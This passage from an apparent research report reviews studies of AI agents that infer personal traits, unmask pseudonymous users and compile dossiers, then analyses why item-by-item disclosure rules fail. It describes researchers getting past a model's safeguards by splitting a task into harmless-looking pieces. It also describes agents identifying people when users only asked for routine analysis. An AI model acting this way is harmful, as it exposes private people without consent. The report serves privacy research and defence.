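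Accuracy also depends on the base rate, meaning how common each answer is in the group. In a group that was 80% male, a program that ignored the text and always answered "male" would be right 80% of the time.

Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, where guessing the same sex every time would be right half the time. GPT-4 identified the writer's sex correctly for 90.2% of them, so base rates alone do not explain its accuracy. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82.2% on similar data.

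Another worry is that the models may have been trained on the Reddit comments and memorized them. To check, Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginning of 720 of the longer comments and compared each continuation with the original. The only close matches were generic material such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The check could not be run on Anthropic's models, and it detects only word-for-word recall, so it would miss facts about a user that a model had retained without the wording. But a model is unlikely to contain much information about an obscure pseudonymous user that did not come from that user's comments, so the result is reasonably reassuring.

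Stereotypes are harder to rule out, because a stereotyped guess is often correct. In the Zurich conversation, the chatbot took clearing snow from a driveway as a sign that the user was male. He was, so the guess would count as a successful inference. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that signals of a writer's race, including dialect, shift models' judgements of the writer's education and employability along stereotyped lines. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measures how often 12 models attribute things to users without support. The rate was 44.8% for invented users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who defied one. In both groups, most of the unsupported attributions were outright fabrications.

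Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, deliberately chose texts that defy age stereotypes. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness in a few sentences. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to the three writers and state their confidence. In another version, the models had to estimate the ages without a list. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years or was a range that included 17.

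| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Correct free estimates for the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Random matching would be right a third of the time, so the three lowest-scoring models did no better than chance, despite reporting fairly high confidence. For five of the six models, guesses made with higher confidence were no more likely to be right. The best results also depended on seeing the options. Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's answer to the right writer in 33 of 36 trials, but usually missed his age when it had to estimate it without options. Three unusual texts cannot show how often such errors happen in general, but they do show that some recent models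 treat a formal style as a sign of age.

By contrast, two members of Du's team checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's inferences by hand and judged every one with a confidence score of 4 or 5 correct. They worked from the same posts as the system, with no independent record of the truth, but the main reason for the different results is probably the material. Their users had written hundreds of comments full of concrete details, while Lee's students had written only a few sentences, so the models had to rely mostly on tone. A confident guess about someone's city based on a bus ticket therefore deserves more trust than one about their age based on style.

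The wording of the prompt also affects what a model infers. Staab and colleagues asked for three guesses even when the evidence was thin. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) lets the model answer "Unknown" and forbids guessing from stereotypes, but allows indirect clues if they are concrete. These rules should prevent some wrong guesses, but the model still has to recognise stereotypes, and the prompt still allows a clue as concrete as clearing a driveway.

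## Can AI agents identify and investigate ordinary people?

A model might infer that a pseudonymous writer is a nurse in Melbourne, aged about 40. To identify her, someone must still find the people who fit that description, compare them with the posts and decide whether the best match is close enough. That used to take a skilled person hours, and few people were worth the effort. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how much of this work AI agents can do and what it costs.

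### Putting names to pseudonyms

In February, Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could name users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, where people publish their careers under their real names, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's activity and removed anything that directly identified them, such as the user's name, account handles and personal web addresses. It left in employers, universities, interests, demographic details and the names of people connected to the user. The researchers then gave the agent the summary and a web search tool.

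The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for 86. (These add up to 337, one fewer than the total number of users, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Its recall, the share of all users it correctly identified, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users (academics and people discussing their careers), with recall of 25% to 52% and precision of 72% to 90%.

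The same researchers also tested the agent on people whose names someone had tried to hide. In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews in which 125 scientists described how they used AI in their research. An earlier study by Li had shown that agents could match the projects in these interviews to published papers. Li tried to identify 24 of the scientists and succeeded with 6, after splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks to get past the model's safeguards.

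Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research, without splitting the job up. The agent proposed 11 names and refused or gave no name for the other 22 scientists. After checking by hand, the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. The other two had academic profiles that partly contradicted the interviews. The researchers report that this is 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more people, and the success rates are nearly the same, at 27% and 25%. Both rates are estimates because neither study had a list of the true names to check against.

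### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study. Lermen and colleagues could not tell how much of its success came from the language model and how much from the search engine, and they could not adjust how cautious it was. So they built a second system, based on the Netflix attack, that works in four fixed stages on a closed set of candidates.

In the first stage, extract, a language model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile. Narayanan and Shmatikov could skip this because Netflix had published its data as a table. In the second stage, search, a program turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's. In the third stage, reason, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the best match or none.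 A more capable model may then check any match closely. In the last stage, calibrate, the attacker gives every proposed match a confidence score and keeps only those above a cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer wrong names but misses more people.

The main test ran in the opposite direction from the agent's. The researchers started with 987 people who had LinkedIn pages and looked for their accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users, as a stalker might who knows a person's name and wants to read their pseudonymous posts. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to this data. The table shows recall at three levels of precision. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

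| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| All stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes, while the older method found one person.

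Part of that gap arises because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their formula for film ratings, and here it had to work with 332 yes-or-no attributes such as programming languages, cities and employers. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores could not separate those correct matches from its errors.

Comparing the second and fourth rows shows more about what language models contribute. Embeddings are good at producing a shortlist that contains the right person, but they often don't rank that person first. Most of the gain at high precision came from having a model read the candidates and compare details. Extra reasoning effort made no difference at 90% precision but a large difference at 99%, presumably because it helped the model reject close but incorrect matches.

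The figures at 99% precision are also the least stable, because so few errors determine where the cut-off falls. When the researchers varied the number of candidates, they got 33.0% recall at 99% precision with the full 89,000, rather than 45.1%. A lower effort setting may explain part of the difference, but a few confident mistakes could also shift the result by several points.

Recall fell gradually as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it dropped from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Without the reasoning stage, it fell faster, from 47.6% to 26.6%. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowered recall by roughly the same number of percentage points, so Lermen and colleagues extrapolated and estimated that the full system's recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has tested the system on pools that large.

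### How much a person has to write

Career details make a Hacker News user easy to recognise, so the researchers also ran a test without such details. They took 9,781 users who had discussed films on Reddit's largest film board and on a smaller, specialised one. They treated each user's posts on the two boards as if from different people, and reduced the posts to film reviews. The system had to match each user's two sets of reviews using only opinions about films.

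At 90% precision, the method matched only 8.5% of users. Recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film on both boards, nearly half of the total, and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common. The method therefore poses little risk to a person who occasionally posts about a popular film, but considerable risk to an enthusiast with two accounts.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues split users' comments by date, leaving a one-year gap between the halves. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening another under a new name. The system searched 10,000 later histories for the matches to 5,000 earlier ones and found about a third of them at 99% precision. The calibration stage here compared proposed matches with one another in a kind of tournament, a method that works only for an attacker with many targets.

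The language models' training data may have included Reddit and Hacker News posts, which could make matching easier. Lermen and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because more reasoning produced better matches and they suspect that most training data lacks LinkedIn pages. For people whose posts are in the training data, it makes little practical difference whether a model identifies them from memory or by reasoning.

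### Would it work on someone who is hiding?

Most of the people in these tests were not trying to hide their identities. The Hacker News users had published a link to their real names, so they had little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town. Removing the link afterwards does not make their posts as guarded as a whistleblower's. The test on split Reddit accounts has a different weakness, because two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate.

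Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for other people, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about careful users. Even if that is right, precision would be lower if the system correctly identified fewer people. Suppose the agent from the first test faced 338 careful users and named only 23 correctly, a tenth as many as before, while still naming 25 wrongly. Its precision would fall from 90% to 48%.

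There is a related problem with targets who are not among the candidates at all. In the main tests every target had a true match, but someone who tries to find a forum user on LinkedIn doesn't know whether that person has a page there. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Let *R* be the recall, *W* the share of those targets whom the system matches to the wrong person, and *F* the share of absent targets for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

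precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*).

When π is small, the last term dominates. Lermen and colleagues put estimated error rates into this formula and report that a version of their system would find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

The test was too small to confirm that result. Among a million such targets, 100 would have a match and the system would find 9 of them. To keep its precision at 90%, it could name the wrong person for only one of the other 999,900 targets, so *F* would have to be about one in a million. But the researchers estimated *F* from about 5,000 absent targets, and a single error among those would already correspond to about 200 wrong names in a million. The 9% must therefore come from a cut-off at which they saw no errors. By the usual statistical standard, seeing no errors in 5,000 is compatible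 with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the 9 right ones.

The formula implies a greater risk for people in small groups. An employer who believes that one of its 500 staff wrote an anonymous complaint has a short list of candidates and a π close to 1, so the writer lacks both of the protections that a stranger on the internet has.

### Linking people when nobody asked

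In all of these tests, the researchers set out to identify people. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also examines what agents do when the user has another purpose.

The first experiment was a new test on 1,000 randomly chosen subscribers from the Netflix data. An agent received a few of one subscriber's ratings, with about half of them changed by a star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks, and had to find the matching record. It could run code but had no web access, and its instructions were a general description in plain English. With eight known ratings, both GPT-5 and the original method found about 99% of subscribers. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2% and the original method found 56.0%.

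The advantage is somewhat smaller than the gap between those two numbers. The original method limits how far apart two dates may be, and the 56.0% comes from a 14-day limit. The researchers had moved dates by up to 21 days, so a 21-day limit is the fairer comparison, and it gave 60.2%. The other model they tested, Claude 4.5, scored only 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. It often did not choose between several plausible candidates, whereas GPT-5 used weak clues such as nearby dates to do so. The pool was also much smaller than the original dataset.

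More importantly, the task now requires less expertise. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to invent a scoring formula and a test for when to trust it. An agent given a paragraph of instructions now does as well or better in most of these conditions, perhaps partly because it learned about their published method in training.

Ko and colleagues then studied the search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They used a language model to remove histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in a CV, and selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A web-connected agent proposed names for these, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them against public evidence. The clues could be as ordinary as a professional speciality and a few local venues. Because the researchers had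 picked promising histories, the result doesn't show what share of AOL users an agent could identify. But as with the Netflix records, a single match exposes the rest of the person's history, which here could include searches about illness, debt, legal trouble or a family crisis.

The InferLink benchmark tests whether agents identify people when the user asks them to, and whether they also do so when the user asks only for an ordinary piece of analysis. Each case contains two sources with overlapping clues that point to exactly one person. GPT-5 made the link in 19 of 20 cases when the user asked for it, and Claude 4.5 made it in 16 of 20 cases when the user had not.

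For example, suppose a dialysis clinic asks an agent to compare anonymous patient feedback with local event listings to find out which evenings are bad for appointments. While explaining a complaint about Tuesdays, the agent says it probably came from the woman who runs the workshops at the conference centre. The manager who reads this only wanted a timetable, and nothing in the request would have made a cautious model refuse.

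With 20 cases, the true rate behind 16 successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Every case in the benchmark also contains a true link. In ordinary files, most people have no counterpart in the other source, so an agent that habitually joins records might produce false links. Ko and colleagues found that a system prompt about privacy could suppress the linking, but the agents then did their assigned tasks less well. Some loss is unsurprising, since much legitimate analysis also involves working out which records belong together.

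### Dossiers on named people

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a named person, using only sources that anyone can query online. The researchers tested it on consenting volunteers and published the results on 1 December.

In one experiment, the agent and professional investigators answered intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent matched the professionals at one eighteenth of the cost. In another experiment, volunteers read the agent's dossiers about them and rated the dossiers as highly accurate. Their median estimate was that the same work would take a person 30 hours.

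According to *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (roughly "AI can already dox everyone", 2026), a press report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), three experienced investigators and the agent tried to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers. The researchers had fixed the questions in advance, and the investigators could use both their professional tools and AI. After about four hours each, the investigators scored 55% on average at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and it reached 78% at an average cost of $70.

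Seven people are too few to estimate a ratio such as 18 to 1 precisely. The contest also covered only online research. Professionals can visit a neighbourhood or telephone a former colleague, which may have easily answered some of the questions they failed to answer online. But the investigators also had AI tools, so the comparison probably understates how much cheaper the agent is than an investigator without them.

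爱范儿 reports that the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 people, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs and costing about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Eighty percent found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

Several of the discoveries were facts that nobody had published. The agent compared the timelines of one volunteer's former and current relationships and found that they overlapped, exposing an affair the volunteer had believed was well hidden. Another volunteer was certain that his home address had never appeared online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it.

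The estimate of 30 hours is weaker evidence than the contest with the investigators, because it comes from volunteers guessing how long an unfamiliar job would take, just after reading something startling about themselves. 爱范儿 notes that those hours would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates, which would make the agent 22 times cheaper. This is close to the ratio from the contest, but it depends on the volunteers' guesses.

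### Errors in a mostly accurate file

爱范儿 also reports that 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. This is compatible with an accuracy rating of 8.2, because a long dossier can be mostly right and still contain an error. If a dossier contained 200 separate claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance of it having no errors would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent was wrong.

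The content of the errors matters more. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook account for the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such a claim could end a career. Volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause significant harm.

The volunteers could spot these mistakes because they knew their own lives. An employer or landlord reading the same file would have only the surrounding text to judge them by. If they checked a dozen claims and found them all correct, they would have good reason to trust the rest, including the false accusation. Outside a study, the person described would usually not know the file existed.

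Mistakes can also accumulate when someone identifies an account and then investigates its supposed owner. In the Hacker News test, one name in ten was wrong. A dossier built on a wrong name could describe that person accurately and still attribute a stranger's posts to them.

### Practical obscurity

Most of the facts in these dossiers were available before anyone built the agent, but the effort of collecting them kept people from using them. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity".

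The idea is best known from a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family business was said to have links to organised crime. The FBI compiles such records from police forces and courts across the country, and much of what they contain is already public somewhere. The court rejected the journalists' argument that a summary of public events could not be private. It saw a great difference between records that a person might find by searching courthouses and police stations one by one and a single computerised summary of them. It allowed the FBI to withhold the file.

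The ruling treats aggregation as a harm in its own right, since the court did not need to find any secrets in the file. But it only settled what the government had to hand over. Other people could still visit all the courthouses themselves, though so few would do so that the ruling didn't need to prevent it.

The legal scholar Harry Surden developed this point in a 2007 article, *Structural Rights in Privacy*, which argues that society relies on costs to restrain behaviour much as it relies on law. If following a person all day is expensive enough, people are fairly safe from it, and a legislature has little reason to write a rule against it. When a new technology removes that cost, people lose a protection that worked like a legal right, even though no court or legislature has decided that they should.

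A simple inequality describes the situation. An investigation is worth paying for when

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of finding something useful, *V* is what it would be worth to the investigator and *c* is the cost. Suppose a recruiter would value knowing whether an applicant is planning a family at $300, and expects to find out half the time. The investigation is then worth $150. She would not pay an investigator $2,200 for 30 hours of work, but she might well pay $100 for a dossier. Nothing about the applicant or the recruiter has changed except the price.

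Lower costs also let investigators search a whole group and then pick out the people with something to hide, instead of needing a reason to pick a particular person first. At up to $4 an attempt, a government could try to identify the people behind 100,000 critical accounts for $400,000 or less. If the agent performed as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 67,000 of them correctly and about 7,400 wrongly. With more careful writers, it would name fewer correctly, but the number of wrong names might not fall. Those errors may not deter a government that wants to frighten its critics.

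The cost of an investigation never protected everyone equally. Intelligence services and rich litigants could always afford to investigate a dissident or an opponent, and some people have long made a living investigating celebrities. Cheap agents make the greatest difference to people who were safe only because nobody would have spent $2,000 investigating them. The agents also help people with good reasons to search, such as a tenant checking a landlord or a reporter with no budget. Someone who wants to know what strangers could learn about them could order their own dossier, and might find it worth $100.

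In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview, a facial recognition company, was testing a tool that starts with a match to a face and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. An investigator using such a tool needs only a photograph of the target, not a name or anything the target has written.

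People can try to make themselves more expensive to investigate. Deleting old accounts and tightening privacy settings removes some of the material, but not copies that others have made. According to 爱范儿, Paleka's team also tried planting false information about one volunteer, including a false birth year, home town and internship dates, and thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent compared sources and reported in the dossier that the person appeared to be deliberately engaging in mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect. The agent spent an extra 5% of its budget checking on her, which would be $5 on a $100 dossier.

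## Why does checking each item separately fail?

Two coin flips are enough to show that a disclosure-level rule, however well drafted, must either reveal some secrets or block harmless information.

### Two coin flips and a secret

Let *A* and *B* be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The secret *S* is their exclusive-or, written *A* ⊕ *B*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

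Someone who knows neither bit gives *S* = 1 a probability of ½. Suppose they learn that *A* is 1. Then *S* is 1 if *B* is 0, and 0 if *B* is 1. Those cases are equally likely, so the probability is still ½. Learning only *B* is just as uninformative, but someone who learns both bits knows *S* for certain:

Suppose a sensitive attribute *S* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and learning either item *A* or item *B* alone leaves the probability that *S* = 1 at ½. Learning both items can still reveal *S* with certainty. A rule that checks each item separately would find that neither reveals anything about *S* and would allow the release of both.

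By the measure that Das and colleagues use, the rise in belief is zero after either bit and ½ after both.

A disclosure-level rule gives *A* and *B* each a fixed label. If it permits both, releasing them reveals *S*. If it forbids *A*, a person who wanted only *A* goes without it, with no gain in privacy. The best policy is to release whichever bit someone asks for first and withhold the other. Fixed labels cannot express this policy, just as they could not for Ines's calendar and food list.

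Ordinary facts can combine in the same way. Suppose a health centre holds an HIV clinic and a diabetes clinic on alternate Tuesdays. Ben's colleague knows that he attends one of them, but not which. The colleague can't work it out from the centre's timetable alone, or from hearing only that Ben has an appointment on Tuesday the 6th, but can infer his diagnosis from the two together. A rule about Ben's personal data would not cover the timetable, which does not mention him.

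Checking items in pairs still misses secrets that only larger combinations reveal. If the secret is the exclusive-or of ten random bits, any nine of them reveal nothing about it, but all ten determine it. A check on every combination of up to nine bits would therefore approve releasing all ten. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since even 30 statements have about a billion subsets.

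### From items to sets

The general point concerns what follows from a set. Let *R* be the set of released items and Cn(*R*) everything a reader can deduce from it. A disclosure-level rule checks that each item in *R* is permissible. The person it protects wants Cn(*R*) to contain no forbidden conclusion. The check does not guarantee this, because

Cn({*x*₁}) ∪ … ∪ Cn({*xₙ*}) ⊆ Cn({*x*₁, …, *xₙ*}),

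and the right-hand side is often larger. It also includes the conclusions that need two or more items as premises, such as the value of *S*. In ordinary words, permission to say each of ten sentences is not permission to reveal everything the ten sentences imply together.

When a conclusion is only probable, a further item can weaken it. If Ines's assistant had also mentioned that she collects her son from school on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, Mark would have had an innocent explanation for her timetable. A cap on the number of items might have blocked that detail, so it would be a poor substitute for examining the whole set.

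Database researchers have studied this problem for decades. Vaidya points out in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* that access permissions cannot stop users from combining the answers to past queries. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* describes a related leak, in which a system computes its answers only from non-sensitive data, but the sensitive data depend on the data it reveals. For example, a company may hide its employees' salaries but show their job grades. If a public pay scale lists one salary for each grade, anyone can look up the hidden salaries.

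The same paper adopts a standard called full deniability, under which answers must reveal no information about a sensitive value. Some earlier systems prevented only the exact value from being worked out. If each grade covered a $2,000 range instead of a single salary, the company would meet that weaker standard but not full deniability.

### Releases add up over time and between people

Suppose a company lets its personnel assistant report total pay only for groups of at least ten people. In March, the assistant reports that a team of eleven earns $62,000 a month. In April, after Priya has left, it reports that the remaining ten earn $55,500. If nobody else's pay has changed, Priya earned $6,500. Both reports complied with the rule, so checking the April request on its own would have found nothing wrong.

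Keeping a separate record for each recipient does not solve the problem either. Suppose Ines's assistant tells Mark when she is free and tells a caterer what she eats. If the caterer forwards the food list to Mark, his estimate rises from just under 5% to about 67%, on the invented numbers used earlier, but the assistant's record for Mark still shows only that he was told when she is free.

To be safe, the assistant would have to assume that everyone it writes to might share what it tells them with each other. But then, if it told a restaurant about Ines's diet in January, it could have to refuse to tell Mark which afternoons she is free in June, even if Mark and the restaurant never have any contact.

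### What the recipient already knows

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can guarantee this, because people may combine its statistics with information they have from elsewhere.

In her example, a person's exact height is secret. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an outsider knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The outsider learns little about Gross's height from that fact alone, but can work it out exactly with the database. This is possible even if Gross is not in the database, so removing her record would not protect her.

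Dwork and Naor (2010) give a fuller proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, using exclusive-or to build the damaging side knowledge. They write the answers that users can learn from the database as a string of bits, *w*. A standard procedure turns *w* into a shorter string *r* that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *w*. They then combine a secret *y* about the data with *r*, bit by bit, to make *z* = *y* ⊕ *r*. The outsider receives *z* and the procedure's settings as side knowledge. On its own, *z* reveals nothing about *y*, but anyone who can also use the database can learn *w*, compute *r* and recover the secret, since *z* ⊕ *r* = *y*.

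The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The database is useful, meaning that people cannot guess its answers in advance.
- It nearly always contains a secret of the relevant length.
- Its answers do not already reveal such a secret to someone without side knowledge.

Dwork and Naor measure the usefulness of the answers by their min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the best single guess is right. For a secret of ℓ bits, the answers need a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ plus a margin that depends on how close to random *r* has to be. A 20-bit secret needs about 80 bits if *r* may differ from true randomness by at most one part in a thousand. A small table of 20 independent figures, each with 16 equally likely values, would be enough.

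The result compares an outsider who has both *z* and the database with one who has only *z*. The first outsider's chance of producing the secret is higher by at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^(−ℓ)),

where γ is the chance that the database contains no suitable secret, μ is a small bound on the chance of finding one without side knowledge, and ε is the imperfection in *r*. If γ and μ are each 1% and the other figures are as above, the gap is about 98 percentage points. A second version of the proof covers databases that give only approximate answers, so adding a little noise does not avoid the problem.

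The theorem shows that damaging side knowledge exists for every useful release, but not that anyone has it. It therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict how often secrets will leak in practice. In the proof, something with full access to the data has to construct *z*, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". The height example is more natural, and Mark's memory of his aunt is more natural still.

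The result also applies to rules that cover the whole set of releases but don't account for what recipients know from elsewhere. A rule covering the whole set needs to include assumptions about what recipients are likely to know.

Encryption avoids this difficulty because the intended reader has a key and an eavesdropper does not. Dwork explains that a database has no such key to separate its users from its adversaries, because they are the same people. Similarly, Mark needs Ines's timetable to plan the workshops, and he also infers her illness from it. Dwork's response was differential privacy, which limits how much one person's presence in the data can affect the results.

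### When a refusal gives the answer

Instead of fixed labels, a database can use query auditing. A program called an auditor checks each new question against those already answered and refuses it if the answers together would expose somebody. This protects Priya's salary, but the refusals can also reveal secrets.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, includes an example by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that combines a sum with a maximum. Suppose an outsider asks for the total of three colleagues' bonuses and learns that it is $15,000. He then asks for the largest bonus. If the answer is more than $5,000, it does not show who received what, so the auditor can give it. If the answer is exactly $5,000, all three must have received the same amount, so the auditor refuses. The outsider can reason the same way, so he learns from the refusal that each colleague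 received $5,000.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a fix called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse a new question without looking at its true answer, using only the questions so far and the earlier answers. The person asking already has all of this and could have predicted the decision, so a refusal gives them no new information about the data.

In the bonus example, a strict auditor of this kind would refuse to give the largest bonus, whatever the true amounts were, because $5,000 is a possible answer and would expose everyone. The drawback is that it would also refuse if the bonuses were $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000, when the answer would have been harmless.

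How many queries an auditor must refuse depends on the data. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, found that an auditor for sums may need few refusals if the database is large. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), the auditor instead works out what each refusal would reveal and allows for it in later decisions. Auditing is harder for a personal assistant than for a large database because nearly every question the assistant receives concerns the same person.

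Suppose Mark asks Ines's assistant whether she has a medical reason for keeping those afternoons free. If assistants answer "no" for healthy users and "I can't discuss that" for ill ones, he can infer from a refusal that she is ill. Giving the same refusal for every user prevents this inference, but then a healthy user's assistant cannot give a harmless and truthful "no".

One assistant cannot keep a condition secret by refusing to answer unless assistants for healthy people also refuse. Suppose 10% of Mark's contacts have a condition they want to hide, and their assistants always refuse to answer. If the assistants of 90% of his healthy contacts say "no" and the rest refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a hidden condition from 10% to about 53%. The same reasoning applies to *Halkin v. Helms*, in which the US government refused to confirm or deny surveillance. That refusal protects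 the secret only if the government also refuses to answer people whose messages it never intercepted.

### How hard it is to check the whole set

An auditor has to work out what the released answers imply together, which is easy for some kinds of data. If the secret values are salaries that could be any number, each published total is a linear equation, and standard algebra quickly shows whether the equations determine anyone's pay.

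Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, studied secrets with only two possible values, such as whether a patient has an infection. They showed that the techniques for continuous values fail here. A small example illustrates why. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each be 1 if a patient is infected and 0 if not, and suppose a hospital publishes three counts:

*a* + *b* = 1

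*b* + *c* = 1

*a* + *c* + *d* = 1

A test designed for salaries would approve the counts, because if the values could be any numbers, many solutions would fit, such as *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.4. But each value has to be 0 or 1. The first two equations make *a* and *c* equal, so *a* + *c* is either 0 or 2, and the third equation rules out 2. That means *a* and *c* are 0, and *b* and *d* are 1. Three counts, each covering at least two people, reveal all four results.

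Kleinberg and colleagues found an efficient way to audit exactly questions about a single range, such as the number of infected patients aged 30 to 45. With ranges in two dimensions, such as age and income, the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They also offered a faster, approximate auditor that errs on the side of refusing. For secrets with a limited number of possible values, Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) later identified every class of statistical question that is easy to audit exactly. All other classes are about as hard as the two-dimensional case, if a plausible conjecture holds.

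Auditing is difficult because there are so many possibilities to check. Sixty patients have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of test results, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 37 years to try them all. Better methods skip most of the combinations, and real questions may be much easier than the worst case, so auditing can still be useful. But a system that must answer promptly will sometimes have to refuse without knowing whether the answer would have been safe.

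An attacker can make an inference that is too hard for the auditor. The auditor has to consider every combination of answers before each reply. The attacker can choose questions whose answers he already knows how to combine, and he can work on them for months.

These results also assume information that a personal assistant does not have. The auditor has a precise definition of the secret, a complete record of past answers and a fixed set of rules for what follows from them. Ines's assistant would have to judge what a stranger might conclude from a lunch order, which it cannot calculate from a set of equations.

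### A better reader learns more

So far, Cn(*R*) has meant everything a perfect reasoner could deduce from *R*, but real readers deduce less. Suppose someone publishes the number 8,051 and says it is the product of two primes. This determines both primes, 83 and 97. A child might not find them, an adult with a calculator would need a little while, and a computer would find them at once.

Much modern encryption depends on problems like this one, with numbers so large that no publicly known method can solve them on existing computers. An encrypted message may contain enough information to determine the original text, but nobody without the key can recover it in practice. Dwork and Naor note that this kind of security holds only under assumptions about what readers can compute.

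What can be concluded from a release therefore depends on who reads it. Let Cn₁(*R*) be what one reader can conclude and Cn₂(*R*) what a more capable reader can conclude. If the second can make every inference the first can, then Cn₁(*R*) ⊆ Cn₂(*R*). If a developer tests a release on the first reader and finds no forbidden conclusion, the second may still be able to reach one. A more capable reader may also examine the release later. Mark may keep the assistant's email for years and then ask a much better model what it suggests about Ines.

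In the Hacker News tests by Lermen and colleagues, the people and posts stayed the same, but at 99% precision the system identified several times as many people when a model reasoned about the candidates as when it only searched for similar profiles. A person who had checked their posts against the weaker version would have underestimated the risk.

Cryptographers plan for more capable attackers by estimating how many steps the best known attack needs and choosing a key long enough to leave a margin. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many steps it takes to infer kidney failure from a food list. A reader can also test the list against every common diagnosis, because there are not many of them. Computation is not a dependable obstacle to the attack that Dwork and Naor describe either, because if it is easy to find a secret in the database, the rest of their construction is easy too.

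Even a perfect reasoner who has only bit *A* has no better than a ½ chance of guessing *S* correctly. Withholding *B* therefore protects the secret from every reader, however capable, unless they can get *B* somewhere else. A rule that relies on missing information can keep working as readers become more capable, unlike one that relies on them being slow or unimaginative.

### What item rules still prevent

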